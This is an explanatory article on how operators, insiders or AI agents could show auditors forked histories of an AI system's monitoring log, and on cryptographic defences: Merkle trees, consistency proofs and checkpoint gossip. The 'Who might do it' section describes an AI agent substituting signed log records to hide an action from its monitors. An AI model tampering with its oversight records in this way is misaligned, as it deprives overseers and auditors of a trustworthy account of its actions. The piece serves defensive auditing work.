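# Preventing AI systems from showing different auditors forked histories of their own monitoring

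## What a monitoring log is and how its holder could fork it

A monitoring log is the ordered record of an AI system's actions and of the checks that people or other programs ran on those actions. Such logs matter most for AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by using tools, for instance to run code or send email. The company that runs the system (the operator) usually writes, signs and stores the log. The log's auditors are the regulators, independent evaluators and customers who want to check it, and they see the entries that the operator gives them when they ask. A log that the operator keeps in this way is a self-held log.

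An operator that holds its own log can keep two internally consistent versions of it and show each to a different auditor. Two versions that share a beginning and then differ are a fork. Cryptographers use the terms "equivocation" and "split view" for showing them to different parties.

### What goes into the log

Some of the entries come from other AI models. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, describes AI companies, outside organisations and governments already using one model to watch another during training, evaluation and deployment. The watching model, called a monitor, typically outputs a verdict or a suspicion score on what the agent it watches has just done. A full log would hold these outputs alongside the prompts that set the agent to work, the tool calls it made, and its overseers' approvals or refusals.

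*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a format for such records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft was one person's submission and expired in September 2026. Each record has a time, an agent identifier, a session identifier, and one of seven action types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation to another agent, escalation to a human or a higher authority, error, or lifecycle event such as a start or a pause. An outcome field separates actions that succeeded from those that a policy blocked. When a person overrides the agent, the record can include the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The format has no type for a separate monitor's verdict, so an operator would have to record an alarm as a blocked action or an escalation.

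Who writes a record matters as much as what is in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a teaching case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's own log records the tool, the recipient, the user it acted for and the permission it relied on. The server that issues permissions separately records that a person approved this one, and the mail gateway records the delivery. The auditor can therefore compare records from three writers. But Zhao points out that, by default, only the agent's own log records each action.

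### Why it stays with the operator

The obvious reason is confidentiality, since raw logs contain customers' prompts, source code, sometimes passwords, and many details of how the monitors work, which would help anyone trying to evade them. Sharif's format partly addresses this by keeping only a fingerprint of each prompt and each set of tool parameters, but even a stripped log shows what a company's agents do all day.

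Volume is another reason auditors might not hold the whole log. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, with one record for each call and one for each response. Sharif's draft recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. At that size, the log would grow by 128 gigabytes a day and reach about 23 terabytes in six months, not counting the prompts. Real records may be far smaller, but even then few auditors would want to receive all of them.

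Then there is the law, which in the European Union places the duty of keeping logs on the companies themselves. The EU's AI Act does this for systems in its high-risk class. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events are those relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to following the product once it is on the market, and to monitoring it in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a concrete minimum: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems the article lists no fields, so an operator has to work out for itself whether a monitor's alarm belongs in the log. (Sharif's draft presents Article 12(2) as a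 demand that logging conform to recognised standards. The paragraph contains no such demand.)

Article 19, in the 2024 text reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same duty for the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 21, a competent authority can get access to the provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and must keep what it learns confidential.

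The European Commission's *Article 74* page lists several such authorities: financial supervisors for banks' systems, data protection authorities or similar bodies for most police and border uses, and, for AI in regulated products, the authorities already responsible for those products. A provider that sells one system for several uses can therefore face several auditors with legal powers, besides any customers and evaluators it deals with by contract.

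The logging duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and toys. The regulation also strengthens the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office may order access to a system, order a company to retain data, enter premises and copy records, and appoint outside auditors. It may also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

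Giving the AI Office a forked log would presumably count as a misleading answer. But someone would first have to detect the fork, and nothing in Articles 12, 19, 21 or 26 requires a company to sign its log or leave any trace of it with an outsider. The six-month minimum for keeping logs makes detection a little harder. Where no longer period applies, an auditor who becomes suspicious after a year may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the entries.

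### What auditors of frontier AI want to see

Whether an agent falls under the high-risk rules depends on its use, as Zhao noted, and a coding agent that works only inside an AI company may well fall outside them. For such systems, access depends mainly on agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious agreement, in which independent experts would verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims. The experts would have access to non-public information such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Automated monitoring would continue between the periodic reviews, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days.

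Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company under audit. Giving two auditors different histories of the same alarm would be such deception, so an AAL-4 audit would need some defence against forks.

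One part of the proposal could make a fork harder to detect. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. That seems reasonable, and companies already treat financial auditors in much the same way. But unless the agreement makes an exception, it also stops two auditors from comparing what they saw, and only someone who sees both versions can detect a fork.

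### Hashes, signatures and trees

The defences use a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's format, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a string with no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string. An auditor who keeps a file's 64-character string can therefore check a year later whether the file has changed.

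A digital signature uses two keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. The signer's computer calculates the signature from the private key and a text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact text. A valid signature is good evidence that someone with the private key signed the text, but not that the text is true or that nobody has used the same key to sign a contradictory one. But a signer confronted with two contradictory signed statements cannot blame a forger without admitting that the private key leaked.

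In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Updating entry 4 to match breaks the match with entry 5, and so on to the end. But a computer can redo the whole chain almost instantly, and whoever holds the signing key can sign the new version. The edit can be detected only if someone has kept a later hash from the original chain where the editor can't change it.

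To check one entry against the end of a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Take a log of seven entries with hashes h1 to h7, and write H(a, b) for the hash of a and b joined together. The operator hashes neighbours in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

- left half: L = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
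- right half: R = H( H(h5, h6), h7 )
- root: H(L, R)

A change to any entry changes the root. To show that entry 6 is in the log, the operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h5, h7 and L. The auditor hashes the entry to get h6, combines it with h5, combines the result with h7, puts L in front, and compares the outcome with the root. The proof grows very slowly with the log. For a million entries, it takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

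To give the auditor a root hash to compare with, the operator signs a checkpoint, which is a short statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, calls this a signed tree head. With a checkpoint and an inclusion proof, an auditor can examine a single entry and verify that it belongs to the log the checkpoint describes, without seeing any other entry. This lets the operator keep the other entries confidential, but the auditor can't tell from the checkpoint and proof whether another auditor holds a checkpoint for a different log.

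### One log, two auditors

Suppose a company lets an agent move a customer database to a new server. Auditor A is a regulator that wants to see staff following up on alarms. Auditor B is a customer that would cancel its contract if it learned that the agent had opened files it had no reason to open. The company gives each auditor seven log entries.

| Entry | Auditor A receives | Auditor B receives |
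|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | Session starts |
| 2 | Prompt: move the database | Prompt: move the database |
| 3 | Tool call: agent reads the table structure | Tool call: agent reads the table structure |
| 4 | Monitor: score 0.04, no alarm | Monitor: score 0.04, no alarm |
| 5 | Tool call: agent opens a file of passwords | Tool call: agent copies the tables |
| 6 | Monitor: score 0.91, alarm | Monitor: score 0.06, no alarm |
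| 7 | Reviewer investigates, replaces the passwords, closes the case | Session ends |

The first four entries are the same, so the left half of the tree, L, is the same too. The right halves differ, so the roots differ too. The operator signs two checkpoints, each for a log of seven entries, and sends one to each auditor.

Auditor A goes through the verification steps in Sharif's draft. The first record has no parent. Every later record names the one before it and contains the right hash, the timestamps never go backwards, and every signature is valid. Auditor B checks the other branch and gets the same result. Inclusion proofs also verify on both branches. If both auditors had kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries, it would not help them detect the fork, because each branch extends it correctly. The operator could give each auditor a valid consistency proof (a short list of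 hashes showing that a later checkpoint only adds to an earlier one).

Sharif's draft forbids two records in the same session from listing the same parent, and here both versions of entry 5 list entry 4. But the verification steps check one chain at a time, and neither chain breaks the rule by itself. A more sophisticated check on a single branch would not help. Zhao proved that if the same records fit one world in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, a sound audit rule must leave the claim undecided. Auditor B's seven records fit both a world in which the company signed one history and a world in which it signed two.

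The auditors can quickly prove the fork by comparing their checkpoints, which give the same log and size but different roots, both signed with the company's key. A root takes 32 bytes and a signature in Sharif's format takes 64, so the two roots and their signatures total 192 bytes. They prove that someone signed two conflicting histories with the company's key, but not which history is true. Both may be false. For example, the alarm may have gone off without anyone investigating it, and the company may then have invented an investigation for the regulator and removed the alarm from the customer's version.

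### Five wrongs that need different remedies

At least five different things can go wrong with the same seven entries, and a defence against one may not prevent another. People often use "tamper-proof" as if it covered everything an operator could do to a log.

The simplest way to tamper with the log is to edit an entry. For example, the operator could change the score in entry 6 from 0.91 to 0.31. Anyone who holds a checkpoint from before the change will find that the entry no longer matches the root. If no one outside holds such a checkpoint, the operator can recalculate the hashes and sign again, and the edit will leave no trace in the log.

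Deleting entry 6 from the middle changes the hashes in the same way, and the same old checkpoint exposes it. Data protection law may require some deletions, however, so Sharif's format includes a "tombstone", a record that replaces the deleted content and keeps the chain intact.

An omission is an event that nobody logged. If the monitor raises an alarm but entry 6 is never written, there is no hash of that event to check the log against. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three and still verifies. The discrepancy might be an omission. Someone might also have rewritten the chain later, which, as Zhao noted, verification cannot rule out without an independent checkpoint, or a person might have used the agent's account.

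Editing a log can also fork it. If the operator edits the log before any outsider has seen it, the result is a single false history. If auditor A already holds the original when auditor B receives the edited version, the same edit creates a fork. A checkpoint of the edited version does not help B detect the fork. Contact with A can help, as can contact with a third party whose signature both auditors require, such as a witness that signs only one history per log.

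An operator can serve an out-of-date view without making any false statement. On the day after the alarm, it gives auditor B the genuine, correctly signed checkpoint for four entries, which do not yet include the alarm. Sharif's format recommends a closing record for each session but does not require one, so a chain that stops after entry 4 passes every verification step. Unlike a fork, this leaves no contradiction, because the operator can send the missing entries later and say they were delayed. Auditor B can object only if a rule limits how old a checkpoint may be. Without such a rule, the operator also gains time to see how the incident develops before deciding which history to commit to.

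### Who might do it

To fork a log without being caught, someone needs a writable copy of the log, use of the signing key, and control over what each auditor receives. The company normally has all three. It may also have a motive, as in the example, where the regulator and the customer would each be satisfied by a different version of the log.

An insider may have nearly as much power to fork the log as the company does. An engineer who administers the logging service could keep a second branch to hide a personal mistake without management knowing. An intruder who steals the signing key can sign any number of histories, but must also show them to an auditor, either by taking over the channel through which the company answers requests or by impersonating the company.

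The remaining candidate is the AI agent itself. METR is working on ways to measure how capable AI systems are of sabotage and how reliably monitors detect it, and an agent trying to hide an action would have a clear reason to tamper with the log. Some designs give it the means to do so. In Sharif's format, the agent signs its records with its own private key, and Zhao observed that agents often record their own approvals. If such an agent can also write to the log's storage, a valid signature no longer distinguishes the company's records from ones the agent has substituted. Moving the key and the storage to a service the agent cannot control would prevent this, but the company runs that service and could still fork the log.

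In the last three cases, the company is or may be deceived too. An honest company therefore has its own reason to want an outside party to hold a checkpoint. If a second history turns up, the company can use the checkpoint to show which history it had committed to before the trouble began.

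## Theory: what consistency proofs show an auditor who works alone

An auditor who has kept an old checkpoint can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which takes only a few dozen hashes even for a log of many millions of entries. Certificate Transparency has used the same kind of proof since its first specification, RFC 6962. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which replaced it, specifies how to build and check the proof. A valid proof shows that an auditor's new checkpoint is consistent with that auditor's old one, but not that either is consistent with the checkpoints other auditors hold.

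### From four entries to seven

The proof depends on how the tree splits. In a log of n entries, the left subtree holds the first k entries, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right subtree holds the rest. Each subtree splits by the same rule. Seven entries therefore split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. This is the tree from the two-auditor example, where L is the hash of entries 1 to 4, R is the hash of entries 5 to 7, and the root is H(L, R). The number of entries determines the tree's shape, so the operator cannot choose it.

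(The full rule adds a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise an operator could pass off a pair of hashes as a log entry, and the same root would fit two different lists.)

When the log had four entries, its root was L. Entries 5, 6 and 7 did not change L, which became the root of the left half of a larger tree. So for an auditor who holds the four-entry checkpoint, the proof is a single 32-byte hash, R. The operator sends R with the new checkpoint, and the auditor checks that H(L, R) equals the new root.

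If the two match, the auditor can be sure that the new log starts with the old four entries. Nobody knows how to find a second pair of hashes that gives the same root, so L must be the left half of the new tree, and L fits only one list of four entries.

The auditor learns almost nothing about entries 5 to 7. The operator could have made up R from 32 random bytes, computed the new root from it, and passed the check. This would become apparent only when someone asked for entry 6 with an inclusion proof. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues have the parties that watch certificate logs also fetch every new entry. These parties should treat an extended failure to provide entries as misbehaviour.

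### From three entries to seven

Four is an easy case because it is a power of two. Suppose the auditor's old checkpoint describes three entries. The old root was H(P, h3), where P is H(h1, h2), the hash of the first pair. That root appears nowhere in the seven-entry tree because h3 is paired with h4 there, so the operator has to send enough hashes for the auditor to rebuild both roots.

To find the pieces, the operator starts at the top of the new tree and walks down towards entry 3, the last entry the auditor already knows about. At each split it notes the hash of the half it does not enter. It first goes left into L and notes R. It then goes right and notes P. In the last pair it goes left, notes h4, and arrives at h3. The proof, read from the bottom up, is h3, h4, P, R.

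The auditor works back up with two running values, one for the old root and one for the new, both starting at h3:

- h4 belongs to an entry that the old log did not have, so it changes only the new value, which becomes H(h3, h4).
- P covers entries that both logs have, so it changes both. The old value becomes H(P, h3) and the new one H(P, H(h3, h4)), which is L.
- R covers only new entries. The new value becomes H(L, R).

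The old value should now equal the root in the old checkpoint, and the new value the root in the new one.

An edit to an old entry makes one of these comparisons fail. Say the operator has changed entry 2 since the auditor's last visit. P now has two versions, one that fits the old root and one that fits the new root. The operator can send only one, and the auditor uses it in both calculations.

The same method works for any two sizes. These are three of the proofs that lead to the seven-entry log:

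| Old size | The operator sends | Old root | New root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | h3, h4, P, R | H(P, h3) | H(H(P, H(h3, h4)), R) |
| 4 | R | L | H(L, R) |
| 6 | H(h5, h6), h7, L | H(L, H(h5, h6)) | H(L, H(H(h5, h6), h7)) |

An auditor on a first visit has no earlier checkpoint, so there is nothing to prove consistency with. If an auditor has two checkpoints of the same size, comparing their roots is enough, and no proof is needed.

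### Why the proofs stay short

Each step down the tree roughly halves the number of entries left, so doubling the size of a log adds only about one hash to the proof. Laurie and colleagues give the upper limit as the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For a log of seven entries the limit is four hashes, and the proof from three entries to seven contains four.

The company that logs two million records a day would have about 364 million after six months. A consistency proof for that log needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, while the log could fill 23 terabytes.

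Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured proof sizes on a working log of almost the same design. They replayed four million system messages from 13 servers in their university department 20 times to make a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took 3,100 bytes on average. With a hash chain, the same proof would have taken about 40 million hashes, or 800 MB.

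The 3 KB figure often cited for checking such a log is the size of an inclusion proof. The consistency proofs in the same experiment were smaller, at 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, depending on how many events lay between the two checkpoints. They were still larger than the formula would give, partly because the prototype sent 20 bytes of search data with every hash.

Proof size matters because auditors tend to skip checks that take too much work. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries it covers. They conclude that every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited. Proofs this small make it practical for an auditor to check every checkpoint it receives.

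### Both branches of the fork pass

In the two-auditor example, both auditors can hold the same four-entry checkpoint, with root L. After the incident, the operator has two versions of the right half. R-A includes the alarm and the investigation, while in R-B the agent copies the tables and nothing goes wrong.

- Auditor A receives R-A, calculates H(L, R-A), and finds that it equals the root in A's new checkpoint.
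- Auditor B receives R-B, calculates H(L, R-B), and finds that it equals the root in B's new checkpoint.

Neither proof contains anything false. Each branch really does extend the first four entries, which is all that a consistency proof establishes.

Auditor A could also ask for an inclusion proof for the alarm, fetch all seven entries and rebuild the root from them, or demand a new consistency proof every week. The operator can satisfy all of these requests from branch A.

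None of this helps, because auditor A cannot distinguish the forking company from an honest one whose only log contains exactly the seven entries that A received. An honest company running the same software would send A exactly the same messages, so any check that raised an alarm about the forking company would also falsely accuse the honest one. This applies even to random sampling and surprise requests, because both companies would answer them in the same way.

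The argument assumes that everything the auditor knows about the events comes from the operator. An auditor with other records, such as those from the mail gateway in Zhao's case, may discover that its own branch is false. But this doesn't prove a fork, because the same discrepancy would appear if the operator had told everyone the same lie. And if auditor A holds the true branch, outside records will only confirm it, even though auditor B is being deceived.

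This analysis also assumes that the auditor hears nothing from other auditors, which can be true even when they think they are in touch. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes two users whose messages to each other all pass through the server they want to check. The server can show them different data and then alter their messages so that they never notice. Two auditors who correspond only through a company's audit portal are in the same position.

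Signing the messages helps only if each auditor has the other's genuine public key, and a key that arrived through the portal may be the operator's. The auditors could exchange keys in person at the start, but people lose keys and have to replace them. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that once this happens, users need some contact that does not go through the server.

Special hardware may not be able to replace the second auditor. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. But *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) assumes that a malicious server can fork its clients even with such hardware. The server's owner can, for instance, start the protected program twice from the same saved state and feed each copy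 different events.

People who design these logs acknowledge the gap. Laurie and colleagues write that a log showing inconsistent views to different clients can circumvent their auditing mechanisms, so that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, builds a log for AI agents on the same kind of tree and attaches a similar caveat. Detecting a fork takes at least two independent verifiers who compare roots, or some outside place where the roots are published. (Zhang's formal statement counts any two different roots as a sign of trouble. That is too broad, because an honest log also gets a new root whenever it grows. The roots have to be for the same size.)

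A self-held log is easier to fork than a public one because a company that answers formal requests from a regulator and a customer knows who is asking. Anyone can query a certificate log, so its operator has to guess which requests come from people who might compare the answers they receive.

### Why the operator cannot undo the fork

Auditors who check alone still constrain a dishonest operator. Once auditor A has accepted the root H(L, R-A), it will accept only later checkpoints that extend that root, and auditor B will do the same on the other branch.

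Suppose the company has second thoughts and wants to return to a single log from entry 8 onwards. The new checkpoint would have to satisfy both auditors. For A, entry 6 must be an alarm, and for B it must not be, but one tree has only one sixth entry. The company therefore has to keep both logs going for as long as both auditors keep coming back with their old checkpoints. (It could close both and open a new log under a new name, but the auditors would presumably ask why.)

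Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, described the same constraint for shared files, which they called fork consistency. If a server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, the two will never again see each other's changes.

Li, Krohn and colleagues built a file system with this property, described in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004). They intended it for projects whose members work on shared code through a server that none of them fully trusts. One of their examples was the 2003 break-in at Debian, a free operating system, where an intruder gained full control of the main code server.

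In the simplest version of SUNDR, the server keeps a list of everything users have read or written, and each user signs every new operation together with the complete history before it. Suppose user A changes a file, and the server hides the change when user B reads the file. B then signs a history without A's change, so neither user's history is the beginning of the other's. Each user's software checks that any history it downloads contains its own last operation. If the server later showed B a new operation from A, A's signature would cover the hidden change, and B's software would notice that the histories conflict. Lecture notes from MIT say that the server "cannot heal a fork", meaning that it cannot rejoin the two histories without being detected.

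Li and colleagues regard this as the strongest integrity guarantee available without a trusted party online. If A changes a file and goes offline before B arrives, B may not know that A was ever there, so the server can discard the change without B being able to tell.

Fork consistency is also called fork-linearizability in later research. *Linearizability* means that all operations appear to happen one at a time, in an order that respects real time. *Verifying the Consistency of Remote Untrusted Services with Conflict-Free Operations* (2013) describes the forked version as a tree of histories, in which each user sees exactly the path from the root to one leaf. The operations along every path are in a proper order, and two users who both see an operation agree on everything before it. A survey, *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (2015), lists a weaker variant called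 fork\*, under which separated groups may still see one operation in common.

Under fork-linearizability, some users may have to wait for others to finish, even when the server is honest. *Fork Sequential Consistency is Blocking* (2008) proves that a weaker condition, which researchers had hoped would avoid this waiting, can also require it. Monitoring logs should largely avoid the problem, since only the operator orders the entries and the auditors only read them.

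In another respect, though, fork consistency protects auditors less well than it protects SUNDR's users. Programmers on a shared project need each other's changes, so if a colleague's work stops arriving, someone will soon ask about it. A regulator and a customer don't expect to see each other's work, so they could stay on separate branches for years without noticing.

Crosby and Wallach's design relies instead on the programs that submit events to the log. These programs receive a signed checkpoint after each event and immediately pass it on to auditors. In a monitoring log, they are the agent and its monitor, which usually both run on the operator's machines.

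The company's remaining work is to record every later event in both logs so that it fits each log's earlier entries. If the reviewer replaced the stolen passwords on branch A but nobody did on branch B, the company needs another explanation on branch B when the agent next logs in with new ones. An attentive auditor might catch a slip, but that would depend more on luck than on cryptography.

If the auditors can contact each other and compare roots for the same log size, they will detect the fork at once. Li and colleagues also suggested a way to limit how long a fork could last even if users never contact each other directly. A small trusted machine, called a time stamp box, would update one file on the server every five seconds. Any two users who both see its latest update know that the server cannot have separated them for more than about five seconds. For a monitoring log, the box would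 be an outside party whose regular signature every auditor expects to find.

### Two checkpoints as evidence

Suppose auditor B does obtain a copy of A's checkpoint. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* requires three lines in the signed text: the log's name, its size and its root hash. It also forbids a log from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before.

A court or a regulator can then check in a minute that the two checkpoints are for the same log and size, that their roots differ, and that both signatures are valid under the company's public key. The company could not honestly sign both, because a given list of entries has exactly one root. The check doesn't require seeing any log entries, so the evidence reveals no customer prompts and nothing about how the monitors work. Nor does it require trusting the auditor who brings the checkpoints.

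The checkpoints must include the log's name, because otherwise the company could reply that they belong to two separate logs. If the company had actually given auditor B a log with a different name, the two checkpoints would not contradict each other.

The same rules give an honest company some protection. Kucherenko and colleagues require a property they call non-frameability and define it through a game. An attacker controls all the users and may send the server anything, while the server follows the protocol. The attacker wins by producing a proof of misbehaviour that passes verification. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. To win with conflicting checkpoints, the attacker would have to forge the server's signature, so a hostile auditor cannot invent a fork to damage a competitor.

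*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to conversations with chatbots. The user and the server both sign a root hash that covers all the conversations in the user's account, which makes it hard for either to disown the record later. The system also has to distinguish forks from harmless branches, such as the one created when a user asks for a new answer to an old question. A similar problem arises in monitoring logs when an agent abandons one approach and tries another. The operator should record both attempts as successive entries in one log, so that nobody mistakes the second attempt for a fork.

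The evidence is less clear when the checkpoints have different sizes. Suppose auditor A's latest checkpoint covers nine entries and B's covers seven. Their roots would differ even in an honest log, so the auditors need a consistency proof from seven entries to nine to tell whether the log has forked. A forking operator cannot produce this proof, which an honest operator could supply immediately, but it can delay by claiming technical trouble. Laurie and colleagues say that an auditor whose check fails generally holds signed proof of misbehaviour, but an operator that never answers gives the auditor no such proof.

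Auditor A can avoid the problem by keeping its own seven-entry checkpoint, which it can compare directly with B's. Crosby and Wallach note that an auditor can safely discard an old checkpoint once a consistency proof has linked it to a newer one. That is true for an auditor who only wants to follow the log's growth, but one who may later need to compare checkpoints with another auditor would do better to keep them all. With the signatures common today, each is at most a few hundred bytes.

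Two conflicting checkpoints with valid signatures do not show who signed them or why. Non-frameability assumes that the signing key is secret. Someone who steals the key can sign a second history and make an honest company look guilty. A guilty company can also falsely claim that its key was stolen, and an auditor cannot distinguish the two cases from the checkpoints alone.

A software fault can also fork a log. Suppose the logging server crashes just after signing the seven-entry checkpoint, and an engineer restores a backup that stops at entry 4. The next three events become entries 5 to 7, and the server signs another seven-entry checkpoint with a different root. Accidents have also forked public certificate logs.

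Investigators need the entries themselves to tell an accident from a lie. A restored backup would explain why the second branch has different events with later timestamps, but not why two records of the same moment show different monitor scores, 0.91 for one auditor and 0.06 for the other. Comparing entries means sharing them, which a strict non-disclosure agreement may forbid even after the checkpoints have proved that a fork exists. The agreement could make an exception for this case. It could also define conflicting checkpoints as a breach whatever their cause, which would give the company a good reason to look after its key and its backups.

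## Theory and simulation: auditors comparing checkpoints with each other

Comparing two checkpoints takes a minute, but getting both to the same person is harder. Researchers working on Certificate Transparency have studied this problem for more than a decade. They use the term "gossip" for users of a log passing each other the checkpoints they have received.

Their version of the problem concerns website certificates. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a certain website, and browsers trust any key that a recognised authority has vouched for. If an authority is hacked or dishonest, an attacker can get a certificate for someone else's website and impersonate it. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs. Organisations called certificate monitors (distinct from the AI monitors that score an agent's actions) read every new entry and warn website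 owners about certificates they never asked for. A dishonest log operator can defeat this by forking the log, showing the victim's browser a branch that contains the forged certificate and showing the certificate monitors a branch that doesn't.

### Routes for a checkpoint

It is impractical for browsers to send each other their checkpoints directly, although that is the obvious remedy. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) explain in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that browsers have no standard way of contacting each other, and that many sit behind home routers or firewalls that make them hard to reach.

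*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft standard that expired without wide adoption, proposed three ways around this. In the first, called pollination, a browser leaves its checkpoints with each participating website it visits and picks up the ones that others have left there. Auditors do the same, so a checkpoint from a deceived browser should eventually reach someone on the other branch.

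In the second, the browser stores the certificates it receives from a website, along with the logs' signed promises to include them. On a later visit, it returns them to the same website, which forwards them to auditors. In the third and simplest, the browser reports everything directly to an auditor its user trusts, such as an employer or a large internet company whose services the user is logged in to.

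Protecting privacy accounts for much of the complexity. A log operator could give one person a checkpoint that nobody else has, and then recognise that person wherever the checkpoint appears. The draft therefore has browsers ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old and any log that signs more than one checkpoint an hour. This leaves at most 336 checkpoints per log in circulation, and many people should hold each of them.

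A working group member replying to the call to adopt an early version raised a more basic objection. The web server attacking a browser may be its only link to the rest of the world, in which case the browser never "compares notes" with anyone. Nordberg and colleagues have browsers resend the same evidence on later visits, assuming that the attack will one day end and an honest server will then receive it. This might eventually catch the attacker, but there is no limit on how long that takes.

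### How far checkpoints spread

Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), used a simulation to test websites as pools. In their first protocol, browser and website attach their latest checkpoints to ordinary web traffic. If the sizes differ, each side requests a consistency proof from the log and, if the proof is valid, keeps the larger checkpoint, because the proof makes the smaller one redundant.

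The second protocol avoids most of those requests by sending the proof along with the two checkpoints it links. The recipient can then check all three without contacting the log.

The simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, based partly on a 24-hour record of real connections from Swiss universities and research facilities. About 2.5 million browsers (one in a thousand) and 287 popular websites gossiped. The log signed a new checkpoint every two hours.

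| | No gossip | Checkpoints only | Checkpoints with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers holding a checkpoint from the last 24 hours | under 22% | 74% | 70% |
| Extra requests to the log, as a share of secure web connections | none | 8.58% | 0.0058% |

The first column is for browsers that remember which certificates they have already checked, so they rarely need to contact the log. Gossip more than tripled the share with a recent checkpoint, and sending the proofs along made the number of extra requests negligible. The result barely depended on how many websites took part. With google.com as the only pool, 64% to 67% of the browsers had a checkpoint from the last day.

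These figures measure how well checkpoints from an honest log spread. Chuat and colleagues did not measure how long a fork would survive, and they acknowledge that the spread of checkpoints does not directly show how well a protocol detects attacks. They also assume that participating browsers and websites do not tamper with the gossip software, although the attacker may add dishonest participants. In principle, the first contact between a deceived browser and an honest website on the other branch is enough to expose the fork. If the two checkpoints have different sizes, however, a missing consistency proof does not prove a fork, so the browser can only pass on a warning that each recipient must check independently.

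*Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to compare checkpoints without relying on browsers or websites to do it. Routers and other network equipment would copy any unencrypted checkpoint that passed through them, and a separate machine would ask the log for consistency proofs. The prototype kept up with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

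To estimate coverage, they traced the routes from about 3,500 networks to each of two log operators' servers once a day for 20 days. If 32 of the most influential networks collected checkpoints, they would cover an estimated 31.6% of the clients of Google's server and 58.1% of the clients of the server run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Coverage is lower for Google because it has servers all over the world, so its traffic crosses fewer networks. Most routes stayed the same throughout, so an uncovered browser tends to stay uncovered, and a fork aimed at it could last a long time. The scheme also fails against an attacker who controls the entire network around the victim.

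Dahlberg and colleagues therefore treat secrecy as most important. An attacker who knows which equipment collects checkpoints can choose victims whose traffic avoids it. The equipment should behave the same whether or not it is collecting, and requests for proofs should go through an anonymity network such as Tor so that the log operator can't tell who sent them.

### Comparing before accepting

In all these schemes, someone may rely on a forked log before anyone detects the fork. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) has certificate monitors compare each new checkpoint among themselves before browsers accept it. Browsers accept only checkpoints that carry the monitors' threshold signature, which a group can produce only if enough of its members contribute a share.

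Each monitor forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the others, then waits twice as long as a message can take to cross the network. If nothing contradictory arrives in that time and the monitor has the matching certificates, it contributes its share.

Suppose a message takes at most five seconds to arrive. Monitor A receives a checkpoint at noon and forwards it to monitor B, which receives it by 12:00:05. If B had already received a different checkpoint from the log operator, it would have forwarded that one to A, which would receive it by 12:00:10. A waits until then before signing, so it would see the conflict in time. The two conflicting checkpoints would also prove the operator's misconduct.

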